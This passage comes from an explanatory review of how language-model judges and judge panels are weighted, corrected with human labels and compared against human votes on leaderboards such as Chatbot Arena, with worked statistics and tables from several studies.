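Most of the gain over simple averaging came from fitting a Bradley–Terry model. Estimating the weights added only another 0.011, which raised the jury's score to that of its best member. The jury is still useful to someone who doesn't know which judge is best, because the worst of the eight scored only 0.157 on its own.

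### When the judges share a mistake

The weights that Qian and colleagues estimated had a correlation of 0.72 with how well each judge agreed with people and 0.90 with how consistent each judge was, meaning how rarely it preferred A to B and B to C but C to A. A judge that always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent, so this kind of fit can give it a high weight.

Suppose three of five judges prefer longer answers and the other two judge correctly. With equal weights, a worse but longer answer wins 3–2. If the fit gives each of the three biased judges a weight of 2 and each of the other two a weight of 0.5, the longer answer wins 6–1, so estimating the weights has made the result worse. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that, without correct answers to compare against, no method can tell a consistent but biased majority from a correct one. Xu and colleagues' model also assumes that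 judges err independently, which Han and Kim's evidence on Arena battles contradicts.

A minority can also be right because it knows more. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three judges of computer code. Answer A is correct but terse, while answer B is polished but has a fatal bug. The one coding expert prefers A, and the two generalists prefer B. Pooling their verdicts gives A a 31% chance of beating B, and collecting more verdicts only makes that result look more certain. Sensitivity weights can't represent this disagreement, because they only adjust how sharply each judge distinguishes between answers, and the expert prefers a different answer.

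Yu and colleagues therefore estimate a consensus ranking, each judge's sensitivity to it, and a pattern of tastes that the consensus doesn't explain. They tested this on four datasets by predicting held-out verdicts. Weighting judges by sensitivity alone improved accuracy by at most about one point over equal weights, and adding tastes raised it by another 1 to 8 points. In the coding example, the consensus still puts B first. The method shows that the expert disagrees, but someone has to decide whether the expert should overrule the others.

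The researchers also added a biased source that always favoured the same group of models and supplied about as many comparisons as all the original judges together. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each method's rankings before and after this change:

| Dataset | Equal weights | Sensitivity only | Sensitivity and tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| MT-Bench | −0.11 | −0.12 | 0.23 |
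| UltraFeedback | −0.26 | −0.27 | 0.62 |
| Xu and colleagues' own data | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 |

Sensitivity weights gave almost no protection against a source with a steady bias. They did better against judges who answered at random, keeping the ranking more stable than equal weights did on three of the four datasets under the heaviest noise. A fit can detect random judges because, unlike a source with a steady bias, they contradict themselves and one another.

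Some comparisons with known answers would help expose such a source. For panels with many bad raters, Chen and colleagues suggest setting each rater's initial quality to the share of these comparisons they get right. Later rounds of fitting could still move the ratings back towards a biased majority. An organiser can make that less likely by keeping the known answers in the data as the choices of a rater whose quality is fixed at 1.

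## Correcting automatic scores with a small set of human labels

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that an evaluator can't separate an answer's quality from the judge's bias toward certain styles of presentation using the judge's verdicts alone, but can use a few trusted labels to test an assumption about that bias. With a few hundred labels, the evaluator can measure the judge's average error directly and subtract it.

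### Subtracting the judge's error

Suppose a judge marks 10,400 answers from one model as pass or fail, and people label 400 of them, chosen at random. On the other 10,000 answers, the judge's pass rate is 0.62. On the 400, the judge's pass rate is 0.63 and the human pass rate is 0.55. The judge's rate is eight points too high on the labelled answers, so the corrected pass rate is 0.62 − 0.08, or 0.54.

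The same sum can be rearranged:

corrected mean = human mean − (judge's mean on labelled answers − judge's mean on the others)

This gives 0.55 − (0.63 − 0.62), which is again 0.54, and shows more clearly what the judge contributes. The judge passed slightly more of the labelled answers than of the others. That suggests the answers people labelled happened to be slightly better than the rest, so the human average should come down a little.

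With n labelled answers and N others, the variance of the corrected mean is

Var(human − judge)/n + Var(judge)/N.

The second term is tiny when N is large. The first depends on how consistent the judge's errors are. If a judge graded every essay exactly one point too high, a single human label would be enough to correct it. But if its errors are erratic, the first term can be larger than the variance of the human labels alone, and the correction does harm. Evaluators therefore multiply the bracket in the formula for the corrected mean by a coefficient α. Setting α to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the simple correction. The value that minimises the variance is

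α = Cov(human, judge) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(judge)).

If the correlation between human and judge verdicts is 0.6, the best α in the example is 0.59:

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin | Equivalent number of human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge only | 0.620 | ±0.010 | – |
| Human labels only | 0.550 | ±0.049 | 400 |
| Simple correction (α = 1) | 0.540 | ±0.044 | 488 |
| Best coefficient (α = 0.59) | 0.544 | ±0.039 | 612 |

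Using the judge alone gives the narrowest margin of error but the worst estimate, because the margin doesn't include the judge's bias. With an unlimited supply of judged answers, the 400 human labels would give the same precision as 400/(1 − 0.6²) = 625 labels without the judge. If the correlation were only 0.3, the simple correction would be worse than ignoring the judge, equivalent to having only 285 labels. The best coefficient would still give the equivalent of 438.

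Statisticians call the version with a coefficient *control variates* and have long used it to reduce noise in simulations. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the same idea to many other estimates, including Bradley–Terry ratings. For a simple average, the two methods are essentially the same.

### What limits the saving

When judged answers are plentiful, the share of human labels saved is the square of the correlation. A correlation of 0.6 therefore saves 36%. For two evenly matched models, with no ties and errors equally likely in both directions, the judge's agreement with people determines the correlation:

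| Agreement with people | Correlation | Human labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.4 | 16% |
| 80% | 0.6 | 36% |
| 85% | 0.7 | 49% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 64% |
| 95% | 0.9 | 81% |

The best judge in the study by Han and Kim agreed with voters about 70% of the time when it chose a winner. Two human experts agreed on 81% of MT-Bench comparisons without ties, and even a judge that agreed with an expert that often would reduce the number of human labels needed by only about 38%.

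High agreement can also come from chance alone. If a model is right 90% of the time and a judge randomly marks 90% of its answers correct, the judge is right about 82% of the answers and its pass rate matches the model's accuracy. The judge's verdicts don't reduce the number of human labels needed, because the evaluator can't know that the pass rate is accurate without those labels.

In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) tested control variates on machine-written summaries and answers to questions. They collected 10,000 human judgments and combined them with overlap metrics such as ROUGE and with a measure of sentence similarity. This reduced the cost of human evaluation by only 7% to 13%. They also proved that no unbiased method using the same metric could guarantee a better result.

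One reason was that the metrics were poor. In the question-answering data, 56% of the distinct answers were correct but scored below 0.5 on ROUGE. The other was that the people disagreed with one another. If γ is the variance between raters of the same output divided by the variance in quality between outputs, the labels do the work of

(1 + γ) / (1 − ρ² + γ)

times as many, where ρ is the metric's correlation with the average opinion of many raters. For ratings of a summary's overall quality, γ was 1, so even a perfect metric would only have doubled the value of each label.

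Chaganty and colleagues got more consistent judgments by asking workers to edit each summary into good English and measuring how much they changed it. This reduced γ to 0.36 and raised the ceiling from 2 to 3.8. But an edit cost about $0.40, compared with $0.15 for a set of ratings. The amount of editing a text needs also isn't quite the same as its quality.

### Savings with language models as judges

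Language models are better judges than word overlap, and the savings have grown, though not by much. Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, applied prediction-powered inference to about 16,000 Chatbot Arena battles among 20 models. They hid most of the human votes, let an LLM judge all the battles, and fitted Bradley–Terry ratings by minimising

human loss on labelled battles − λ × judge loss on labelled battles + λ × judge loss on the others.

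As in Arena's factuality ranking, each loss measures prediction error, and λ has the same role as α. The two judge terms cancel on average, so the judge can make the ratings steadier without biasing them towards its own preferences. Depending on the judge, the ratings were as precise as they would have been with 20% to 35% more human votes and no judge. A 25% gain means that the same precision needs 20% fewer labels.

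The coefficient also mattered in the same study when ranking models of protein function, where laboratory measurements took the place of human labels. The simple correction did worse than using those measurements alone, while the tuned version increased the effective sample size by about 50%.

*Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025) estimates win rates between pairs of models instead of ratings for a whole field. On Chatbot Arena data, using GPT-4 as a judge reduced the number of human votes needed by 12.2%, and using Skywork-8B, a small reward model, reduced it by 8.3%. For each model they evaluated, Zhou and colleagues then trained Skywork-8B further on Arena votes from battles that didn't involve that model. This increased the reduction to 24.8%, so votes on old models can lower the number of votes needed to evaluate a new one.

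| Study | Automatic scores | Human labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| Chaganty and colleagues | Text metrics, on summaries and answers | 7–13% |
| Boyeau and colleagues | LLM judges, on Arena ratings | 17–26% |
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-4, on Arena win rates | 12% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Reward model trained on Arena votes | 25% |
| Zhou and colleagues | The same method, on MT-Bench | 13% |

Zhou and colleagues suggest that evaluators check in advance whether the effort is worthwhile by labelling a small sample and using the squared correlation to predict the saving. In their tests, this prediction matched the actual saving almost perfectly, and estimating α from the same labels added negligible bias. Without correction, even the retrained judge had a large error that more verdicts didn't remove.

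### Why a judge can't save more than half the labels at the frontier

New models are often better than the models available to judge them, and grading them against a weaker model's answers can reverse their ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more, so their true scores are 85 and 95. If the judge's answers serve as the key, A scores 95, because it disagrees with the judge only on the 5 extra questions it got right. B disagrees with the judge on 15 questions and scores 85.

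*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that this reversal always happens when the questions have two possible answers and every model is right wherever the judge is right. In a test with real models, scoring the ten best models on MMLU against answers from Llama 3 70B, which had 79% accuracy, scrambled their order but did not fully reverse it.

A correction with human labels removes this bias. Dorner and colleagues asked how many labels it could save, and proved a limit under these conditions:

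- Human and judge scores are both binary, such as right or wrong.
- People label a random sample, and the judge scores as many further answers as the evaluator likes.
- The estimate has to be unbiased, whatever errors the judge makes.
- The judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model is right.

No method can then make the human labels do the work of more than twice as many.

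The proof starts from the Cramér–Rao bound, a general limit on how precise an unbiased estimate can be. It shows that the tuned correction is the best possible method here, so the saving depends entirely on the correlation. Dorner and colleagues then searched for the judge with the highest correlation that the last condition allows.

Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the judge's verdict is correct on 90 of them. The judge's ten mistakes do least damage if it catches all ten wrong answers but also fails ten right ones. Only half of the 20 answers it fails are then wrong. The squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels is 0.44, so each label gives as much precision as 1.8 labels would without the judge. If the model and the judge are both right 99 times out of 100, the figure rises to 1.98, and it approaches 2 but never exceeds it as their accuracy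 increases further. Whenever a judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model, at most half of the answers it fails are really wrong.

The ceiling is higher for better judges. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the ceiling for the tuned correction is 4. A judge can be this much more accurate than a frontier model when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, for example when the judge has a reference solution. A judge that reports a probability gives more information than one that reports only pass or fail, but Dorner and colleagues proved that the ceiling of 2 still holds for the tuned correction if such a judge is no more accurate than the model.

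When Dorner and colleagues used right-or-wrong scores, strong judges reduced the number of labels needed on MMLU as a whole by more than a factor of 2 only when judging Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. When Llama 3.1 405B gave probabilities instead, it also slightly exceeded 2 in judging Llama 3 70B, which was only about 5% less accurate. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 came close to 2 for some models but stayed below it. That is still much better than the 12% saving, or a factor of 1.14, that Zhou and colleagues found for the same judge and benchmark. But Dorner and colleagues used the experts' majority verdict, dropped ties and pooled each model's results against all its opponents, while Zhou and colleagues kept ties and looked at one pair of models at a time. Zhou and colleagues' lower figure is probably the better guide for separating two close competitors.

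The theorem's ceiling of 2 doesn't apply to those close contests. Two equal models each win half their battles, and a judge that agrees with voters 70% of the time is more accurate than that in the theorem's sense. But the correlation is only about 0.4 and the saving about 16%, so the judge's weak agreement with people limits the saving more than the ceiling would.

Halving the number of expert labels is useful for a leaderboard, but the number required stays in the same order of magnitude. If placing a new model would take 1,000 expert labels without a judge, it still takes at least 500 with a judge that is no better than the model, however many verdicts are collected from the judge.

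### Rating a model before anyone has voted on it

Some methods use human judgments of older models instead of collecting labels for the new one. Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, used eight open-weight judges to predict the human ratings of 55 Arena models. Each judge saw the two answers in a battle in both orders and graded them from 1 to 10 on six criteria. The score gap was the average difference between the two answers' grades.

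The usual method counts any positive score gap as a full win. This put the models in nearly the right order but missed their human ratings by 45.9 Elo points on average, because it rated strong models too high and weak ones too low. A model that was slightly better in most battles got the same record as one that was far better in most of them.

Kargi and Salinas instead converted the gap s into a soft win probability, 1/(1 + e^(−βs)). If β is 0.5, a lead of half a point counts as 56% of a win and a lead of four points as 88%. They fitted β for each judge to human votes on battles that didn't involve the model they were rating. The average error fell to 17.9 points, ranging from 13.6 for the best judge to 24.5 for the worst. The order of the models hardly changed, so the improvement was almost entirely in the distances between them.

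They also put an interval around each prediction with a method called *conformal prediction*. For each model that has both a human rating and a judge-based one, they divide the prediction error by the standard error of the judge-based rating. With 27 such models and a target of 90%, the second-largest ratio sets the width of the interval for a new model. If the new model is like a random draw from the same population as the 27, the interval will contain its human rating at least 90% of the time.

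In tests on the other 28 models, the intervals contained between 92% and 96% of the human ratings, depending on the judge. The typical interval was 74 to 143 points wide, compared with 132 to 261 points when judgments were counted as full wins and losses. Even 74 points is wide on a leaderboard where neighbouring models are often a few points apart. The 90% guarantee is an average over models, so the intervals could miss most models from one company and still meet it. It also no longer holds if new models differ systematically from the old ones. Soft probabilities don't remove a judge's preference for models from its own family.

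Arena's AutoEval takes a similar approach, but with a reward model instead of a general-purpose judge. Arena reports that this model, trained on millions of votes, predicts people's choices 8% to 10% more accurately than GPT-5 and two Gemini 3 models. It can rank a new model in under an hour. Arena labels the score "AutoEval" and updates it once enough human votes arrive. Despite the similar name, Arena's AutoEval doesn't include the correction that Boyeau and colleagues proposed, which needs human votes on the new model.

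The rank correlation between AutoEval scores and later human scores was above 0.98, but it could be that high even if AutoEval misordered closely ranked models. In a wide field, most of the correlation comes from separating good models from bad ones, which is easy. If the measure is Spearman's, the correlation for 40 models is still 0.996 when the first swaps places with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, or when the top five are in reverse order and the rest are correct.

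Arena's results by size of gap are more useful:

| True gap between two models | Win rate it implies | AutoEval picks the better model |
|---|---|---|
| More than 15 points | Above 52.2% | 100% of the time |
| More than 10 points | Above 51.4% | More than 90% of the time |
| Less than 5 points | Below 50.7% | Human votes can't separate them either |

These results are good, and much more precise than the intervals of Kargi and Salinas. They support Arena's suggestion to pick the most promising models from a large pool before collecting votes. They don't settle the order at the top, where gaps of less than five points are common. Arena also says it has to keep retraining the reward model on new votes, because people's preferences keep shifting and differences between models are getting subtler. A model with a new style of answer would be a harder test than the average new release.

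### Choosing which answers people label

The correction assumes that the labelled answers are a random sample. Labelling only the answers on which the judge has low confidence can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose the judge's scores are 2 points too high on the 80% of answers where its confidence is high, and 20 points too high on the rest. Its average error is 5.6 points, but an evaluator who labels only the low-confidence answers will subtract 20. Evaluators can still oversample those answers if they also label some high-confidence ones and weight each label by the inverse of its probability of selection.

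Arenas have this problem because they choose pairs of models according to earlier votes. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends the correction to such data. Its method, PP-Rank, weights each vote by the inverse of the probability of choosing that pair, as LMSYS does when using votes alone. It also gives the judge a separate coefficient for each pair, which shrinks towards zero where the judge is uninformative.

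Extra precision would help. In an October 2026 snapshot of Arena's mathematics leaderboard, the top model could have ranked anywhere from 1st to 29th. In synthetic tests, PP-Rank cut evaluation costs by up to 53% without losing precision. Much of the saving comes from favouring cheaper comparisons, so it doesn't mean 53% fewer votes. Sargent and colleagues also proved that unless the judge is perfect, a site has to keep choosing some of its pairs at random. If it shows only the models it favours, it will eventually be unable to correct the judge on the others.

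### Enough labels for each model

Another shortcut is to measure the judge's errors on one model and apply them to all. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) contrasts prediction-powered inference with an older approach that treats the judge like a medical test with known error rates. Suppose labels on model A show that the judge passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If the judge passes 62% of model B's answers, the true share of right answers θ should satisfy 0.9θ + 0.2(1 − θ) = 0.62, which gives 60%. But if B's wrong answers are more persuasive and the judge passes 30% of them, the true share is 53%.

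*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also argues in general terms that comparing models is more fragile than scoring one, because the judge's error rates may differ between models. An uncorrected judge may already put the models in the right order if its error rates are equal across them, but otherwise each model needs its own labels.

Distinguishing closely matched models takes many human labels. An evaluator needs about 4,950 per model for a difference of two percentage points in pass rate to equal two standard errors, assuming pass rates near 55% and separate samples for each model. A judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.6 with the human labels reduces this to about 3,170. Labelling both models' answers to the same questions can reduce it further, as can choosing α to suit each comparison. However, Dorner and colleagues warn that using a different α for each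 comparison gives one model several scores, and the results may no longer form a consistent ranking.

### What counts as the right answer

The correction moves the judge's average towards the human labels, whether or not the labels are right. If voters overlook factual errors that the judge detects, the correction makes the score a less accurate measure of factual quality. The confidence interval won't show this, because it describes uncertainty about how people would label the answers.

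An evaluator who distrusts casual votes can correct them with expert labels. Boyeau and colleagues suggest combining many crowd labels with a small number of expert ones, using the crowd in place of the judge and the expert labels as the target. The calculation is the same as with an automatic judge. Dorner and colleagues' theorem also applies to the crowd, so if its majority verdict is less accurate than the model under evaluation, its votes can't replace more than half of the expert labels.

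## When a combined score is more reliable than a single one

Suppose three scoring methods estimate the same quality on a 100-point scale, each with a typical error of 10 points. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the average of the three scores has an error of 10/√3, or 5.8 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, they cancel much less, and the average is off by 8.6 points. For k methods with the same error e and a correlation r between each pair, the formula is

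error of the average = e × √((1 + (k − 1)r)/k).

Averaging can also make a score worse. If one method has an error of 4 points, two others have errors of 12 each, and the errors are independent, the equal average has an error of √(4² + 12² + 12²)/3, or 5.8 points, so the evaluator would do better to use the first method alone. With two methods whose errors are independent, an equal average is more accurate than the better method only if the worse one's error is less than 1.73 times as large.

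Unequal weights can make the combined score slightly more reliable than the best method alone. Giving the best method 82% of the weight and the others 9% each lowers the error to 3.6 points, compared with 4 for the best method by itself. But to set those weights, the evaluator has to know how large each method's errors are, which is also enough to identify the best method and use only that. No set of positive weights removes a bias that all three methods share, such as a bias toward long answers.

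The arithmetic also holds only if the methods measure the same thing. Suppose a model deserves 90 for factual accuracy and 60 for how much people like its answers. The average, 75, measures a new quality that somebody defined by choosing equal weights, and it isn't a better estimate of either number. Correcting a judge with human labels avoids this problem because human judgement remains the only target. Using the judge this way reduced the number of human labels needed by 7% to 26%.

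### Nine judges and about two votes

Survey statisticians express the effect of correlation as an effective number of raters:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Three methods with a correlation of 0.6 are worth 1.36 independent ones. Adding more methods raises this number toward a limit of 1/r, where r is the correlation, so even a thousand would be worth less than 1.7.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine LLM judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the tasks, MNLI and SNLI, ask whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A third, AlphaNLI, asks which of two explanations is more plausible. Each task had 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the most common label. On MNLI the average correlation between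 two judges' errors was 0.391, which gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective votes.

Kohli also calculated how accurate a majority vote would have been if the judges had made their errors independently, allowing for some items being harder than others. The last row below comes from RewardBench, where the judges picked the better of two answers.

| Task | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Panel if errors were independent |
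|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel scored lower than its best member on three tasks and tied with it on the fourth, but it scored higher than the average member. On MNLI, the nine judges averaged 67.5%, so voting gained 4.5 points over picking a judge at random.

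The comparison with the best judge is slightly unfair to the panel, because Kohli identified that judge using the same labelled items. Picking the top scorer of nine could inflate its score by a point or two, but that isn't enough to explain its 6.5-point lead on SNLI. However, the best judge was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI, so an evaluator without labels for the task wouldn't have known which to choose.

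Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they seemed. All nine judges gave the same label on 319 MNLI items, and that label was wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). If the judges' errors had been independent, they would have been unanimously wrong about 0.02% of the time.

The obvious remedies did little. Using only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason before voting raised the correlation between them. Weighting votes by accuracy, or estimating each judge's error rates from the votes, closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual panel and an independent one.

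Adding more judges doesn't help much either. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 judges on the same three tasks and got between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. They also found that the split of labels among the judges was about as close to the split among the 100 people as that of two to four randomly chosen people would be.

Choosing judges for variety may be more useful than adding more of them. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two. On all three tasks and on a set of online comments, some of these swaps made the panel more varied and more accurate, even though the removed judges ranked 1st to 6th for accuracy and their replacements ranked 15th to 32nd. The accuracy gains were only 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. Some of that gain probably comes from the search, because the researchers picked the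 winning panels from thousands of candidates using the same items they scored them on.

All these figures describe single items. Over many items, shared errors distort a ranking only when they favour particular models. We can't tell from Kohli's tasks whether the errors do this, because most of the tasks don't involve competing models.

### Four yardsticks

A combined score could be better than a single one in at least four ways:

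- **Repeatability**: the ranking comes out the same with new questions, raters or runs.
- **Agreement with fresh human votes**: the ranking matches choices that people make later, on requests the score has not used.
- **Prediction of results in use**: models that rank higher do better at the work people give them.
- **Resistance to gaming**: a developer can't raise the score without improving the model.

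Repeatability is the easiest kind of reliability to achieve, since adding questions and judges nearly always reduces random variation. It is also the least informative, because a biased judge can give almost the same results every time.

Agreement with human votes is the most common test of a composite score, but the test is circular if the score already includes those votes. Suppose an organiser builds a score from 75% human votes and 25% random numbers, with both parts varying equally. The score will have a correlation of 0.95 with the votes. With equal parts of votes and random numbers, the correlation is still 0.71. A high correlation between Arena's factuality-adjusted ranking and its ordinary ranking would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the fact checks work.

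The organiser can remove the circularity by building the composite from half of the votes, then comparing how well it and a ranking by votes alone predict the other half. But a composite may do worse on this test because it corrects for errors that voters overlook. If fact-checking lowers the rank of a model that makes such errors, the adjusted ranking will predict the other votes less well, since those voters will overlook the errors too.

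### Small panels that beat most of their members

The best-known case for panels is *Replacing Judges with Juries*, by Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024). They compared GPT-4, then the usual choice of judge, with a panel of Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-3.5 and Command R. Command R is made by Cohere, where all the researchers worked. On three sets of factual questions, they measured how well GPT-4 and the panel agreed with Cohere's annotators about whether an answer contained the reference answer. The panel decided by majority vote. On the Arena-Hard requests, the panel averaged its members' scores, and the researchers compared the rankings from GPT-4 and the panel with Chatbot Arena's ranking by human votes.

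| Judge | Natural Questions (kappa) | TriviaQA (kappa) | HotpotQA (kappa) | Arena order (tau) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 | 0.667 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 | 0.676 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 | 0.722 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 | 0.730 |
| Average of the three members | 0.736 | 0.885 | 0.840 | 0.709 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 | 0.778 |

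The panel beat the average judge every time and the best judge three times out of four. Kohli writes that this study compared the panel only with the average judge, but the study's tables list each judge separately, and they show that the two studies reach different results. Unequal error rates among the judges may explain part of the difference. On Natural Questions, the three judges were about equally good, and voting helped. On HotpotQA, Haiku was clearly better than the other two, and their votes pulled the panel's score slightly below Haiku's.

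The panel beat its best member only by small margins. Judging by the taus, the Arena test seems to have covered nine models, in which case the panel put about one more pair in the right order than GPT-3.5 did. Much of the panel's lead over GPT-4 on Natural Questions came from GPT-4's prompt. When Verga and colleagues told GPT-4 not to "overthink", its kappa rose from 0.627 to 0.725. The same instruction made GPT-3.5 a much worse judge, so anyone using a single judge has to find the right prompt for it. The panel also cost seven to eight times less than GPT-4 Turbo, which may be the better reason to use it.

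*Decentralized Arena* (Yin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea by having every model under evaluation judge the others. The method first compares a new model with the one in the middle of the current ranking, and all the rest vote on which gave the better answers. If the new model wins, it is compared with the model in the middle of the upper half, and so on until it has a rough position. Comparisons with its neighbours then determine its exact position. The votes of higher-rated models count for more. The method took about 520,000 judgments on the MT-Bench questions, compared with 2.2 million for judging every pair.

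The ranking from a crowd of judges had a Spearman correlation of 0.974 with Chatbot Arena's across 66 models. MixEval, the best rival benchmark, reached 0.965 without a judge. It scores answers to questions that have known answers and were chosen to resemble what users ask. Choosing questions this way therefore produced nearly as much agreement with voters as using a crowd of judges.

The researchers also compared the crowd with single judges using the same method:

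| Judge | MT-Bench questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.815 | 0.934 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.930 | 0.932 |
| Qwen2 70B | 0.938 | 0.942 |
| All models | 0.956 | 0.952 |

The crowd came first in both columns, though only just ahead of Qwen2. On MT-Bench, the two rankings placed models an average of exactly one place from their Arena positions. Yin and colleagues list GPT-4o as a fourth single judge, but the comparison omits its results, and it might have been the strongest. The crowd's clearest advantage was protection against a bad choice of judge. Llama and Gemma tended to vote for themselves and related models, which raised those models' ranks sharply.

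This ranking was highly repeatable. Over five runs that added the models in different orders, its correlation with the Arena averaged 0.957, with a standard deviation of 0.002. Part of the method favours consistency by design, by keeping the questions on which the ranking is closest to the average over all questions. This removes bad questions but could also remove a good one that most models answer badly in the same way.

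The panel in Han and Kim's study of newer models did less well. Its majority vote had a tau of 0.78 with the voters' ranking, compared with 0.89 for each of the two best judges and 0.66 for the average judge.

### Adding multiple-choice questions to an LLM judge

Panels combine several judges that use the same method. In *SuperCLUE*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether two different methods, multiple-choice questions and a language-model judge, together predict human votes. They collected 9,900 votes from Chinese users who compared anonymous models. They also wrote 300 open questions, each with a follow-up, and had GPT-4 judge the models' answers against ChatGPT's. They then turned the opening questions into multiple-choice ones with a fixed answer. They measured users' preference for each model by the share of comparisons it won or tied. The combined score did not include these votes,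 so the test avoids the circularity described above.

A score combining 49% multiple-choice accuracy and 51% GPT-4's verdicts on the follow-up questions had a correlation of 0.940 with the users' results, higher than any single score. Multiple-choice accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.795, and GPT-4's verdicts had correlations of 0.875 on the opening questions and 0.899 on the follow-ups.

However, the researchers chose the weights to maximise this correlation and had no other data to test them on. The mix couldn't have done worse than its best part, because the search was free to give the other parts a weight of zero. The sample was also tiny. The published scores reproduce the reported correlations only with five models, although seven have results from users. Adding the other two changes the picture:

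| Models included | Multiple choice | Follow-ups, judged by GPT-4 | The 49:51 mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five that reproduce the paper's figures | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Those five and Claude Instant | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| All seven, including RWKV | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.61 |

The combined score does barely better than multiple choice alone with six models, and worse than GPT-4's verdicts with seven. Leaving RWKV out may be justified, since its overall result with users was 80% but its results in the ten categories never exceeded 65%. Even so, a finding that depends this heavily on one or two models is very weak evidence that combining the methods helps.

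### Weighted mixes of translation metrics

Machine translation offers a better test, because researchers can set the weights using one year's human ratings and check them on another's. *MetaMetrics-MT* (Anugraha, Kuwanto and colleagues, 2024) used professional annotators' ratings from the 2020 to 2022 WMT contests to weight nine metrics that compare a translation with a reference. Six of the metrics received a weight of zero. Of the remaining three, MetricX-23, a model trained on human ratings, received more than twice the combined weight of the other two.

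They then tested the mix on the 2024 contest. The yardstick was agreement with new human ratings, both on single segments of text and on the order of whole systems:

| Score | Average of both levels | Single segments | Whole systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mix | 0.725 | 0.596 | 0.853 |
| MetricX-24 | 0.721 | 0.586 | 0.857 |
| XCOMET | 0.719 | 0.576 | 0.862 |

The combined metric performed best of all the metrics on segments, which Anugraha and colleagues had tuned it for, but did worse than both of its closest rivals at ranking systems. Tuning the weights on system rankings might reverse that, but there would be far fewer data points to tune on, since each contest has thousands of segments and perhaps 20 systems per language.

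The mix was at a disadvantage because it relied mainly on the 2023 version of MetricX, while the main metric it was compared with was the 2024 version. Combining older metrics therefore helped about as much as a year's progress on the best one. Without reference translations, a second mix scored about 0.68, below the best single metric's 0.714.

Lavie and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, report that large language models ranked whole systems well, but reference-based metrics beat them at scoring single segments. Using each where it is stronger may be better than averaging them for both tasks.

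### Agreement as a sign of correctness

People often trust a result more when several methods or models agree on it. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) tested whether this trust is justified, using graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics with known answers. Most of the study concerns a model's agreement with itself. Fifty-three members of a university course asked models from the GPT-4.1 family each question 50 times, collecting 265,000 answers in all, and recorded how often the most common answer appeared.

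When a model's repeated answers to a question agreed more, they tended to be right, but the correlation was only 0.20 to 0.59, depending on the model and the subject. GPT-4.1, the largest model, gave the most consistent answers but was no more accurate than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. When at least 80% of its answers to a science question matched, the shared answer was wrong 48% of the time.

*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) reanalyses the data and points out that each participant wrote their own prompts and that nobody logged the exact version of the model. Differences in prompts could therefore explain some of the pattern. Ding repeated the main comparison on 48 questions with one prompt and a logged model version, and GPT-4.1 was again more consistent than the mini model but equally accurate.

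In a smaller part of the study, Ding compared models from different companies on 46 science questions. Ding took the questions that both GPT-4.1 and a Claude model got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. GPT-4.1 matched Claude Haiku 4.5 on 10 of 15 such questions, where chance would give about 5, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 10 of 14. It matched Claude Opus 4.7 on 6 of 12, which could be chance. Some of the questions may have a wrong answer key, which would make correct models look as if they shared an error. The numbers are small, but they fit Kohli's finding that judges from different companies fail on the same items.

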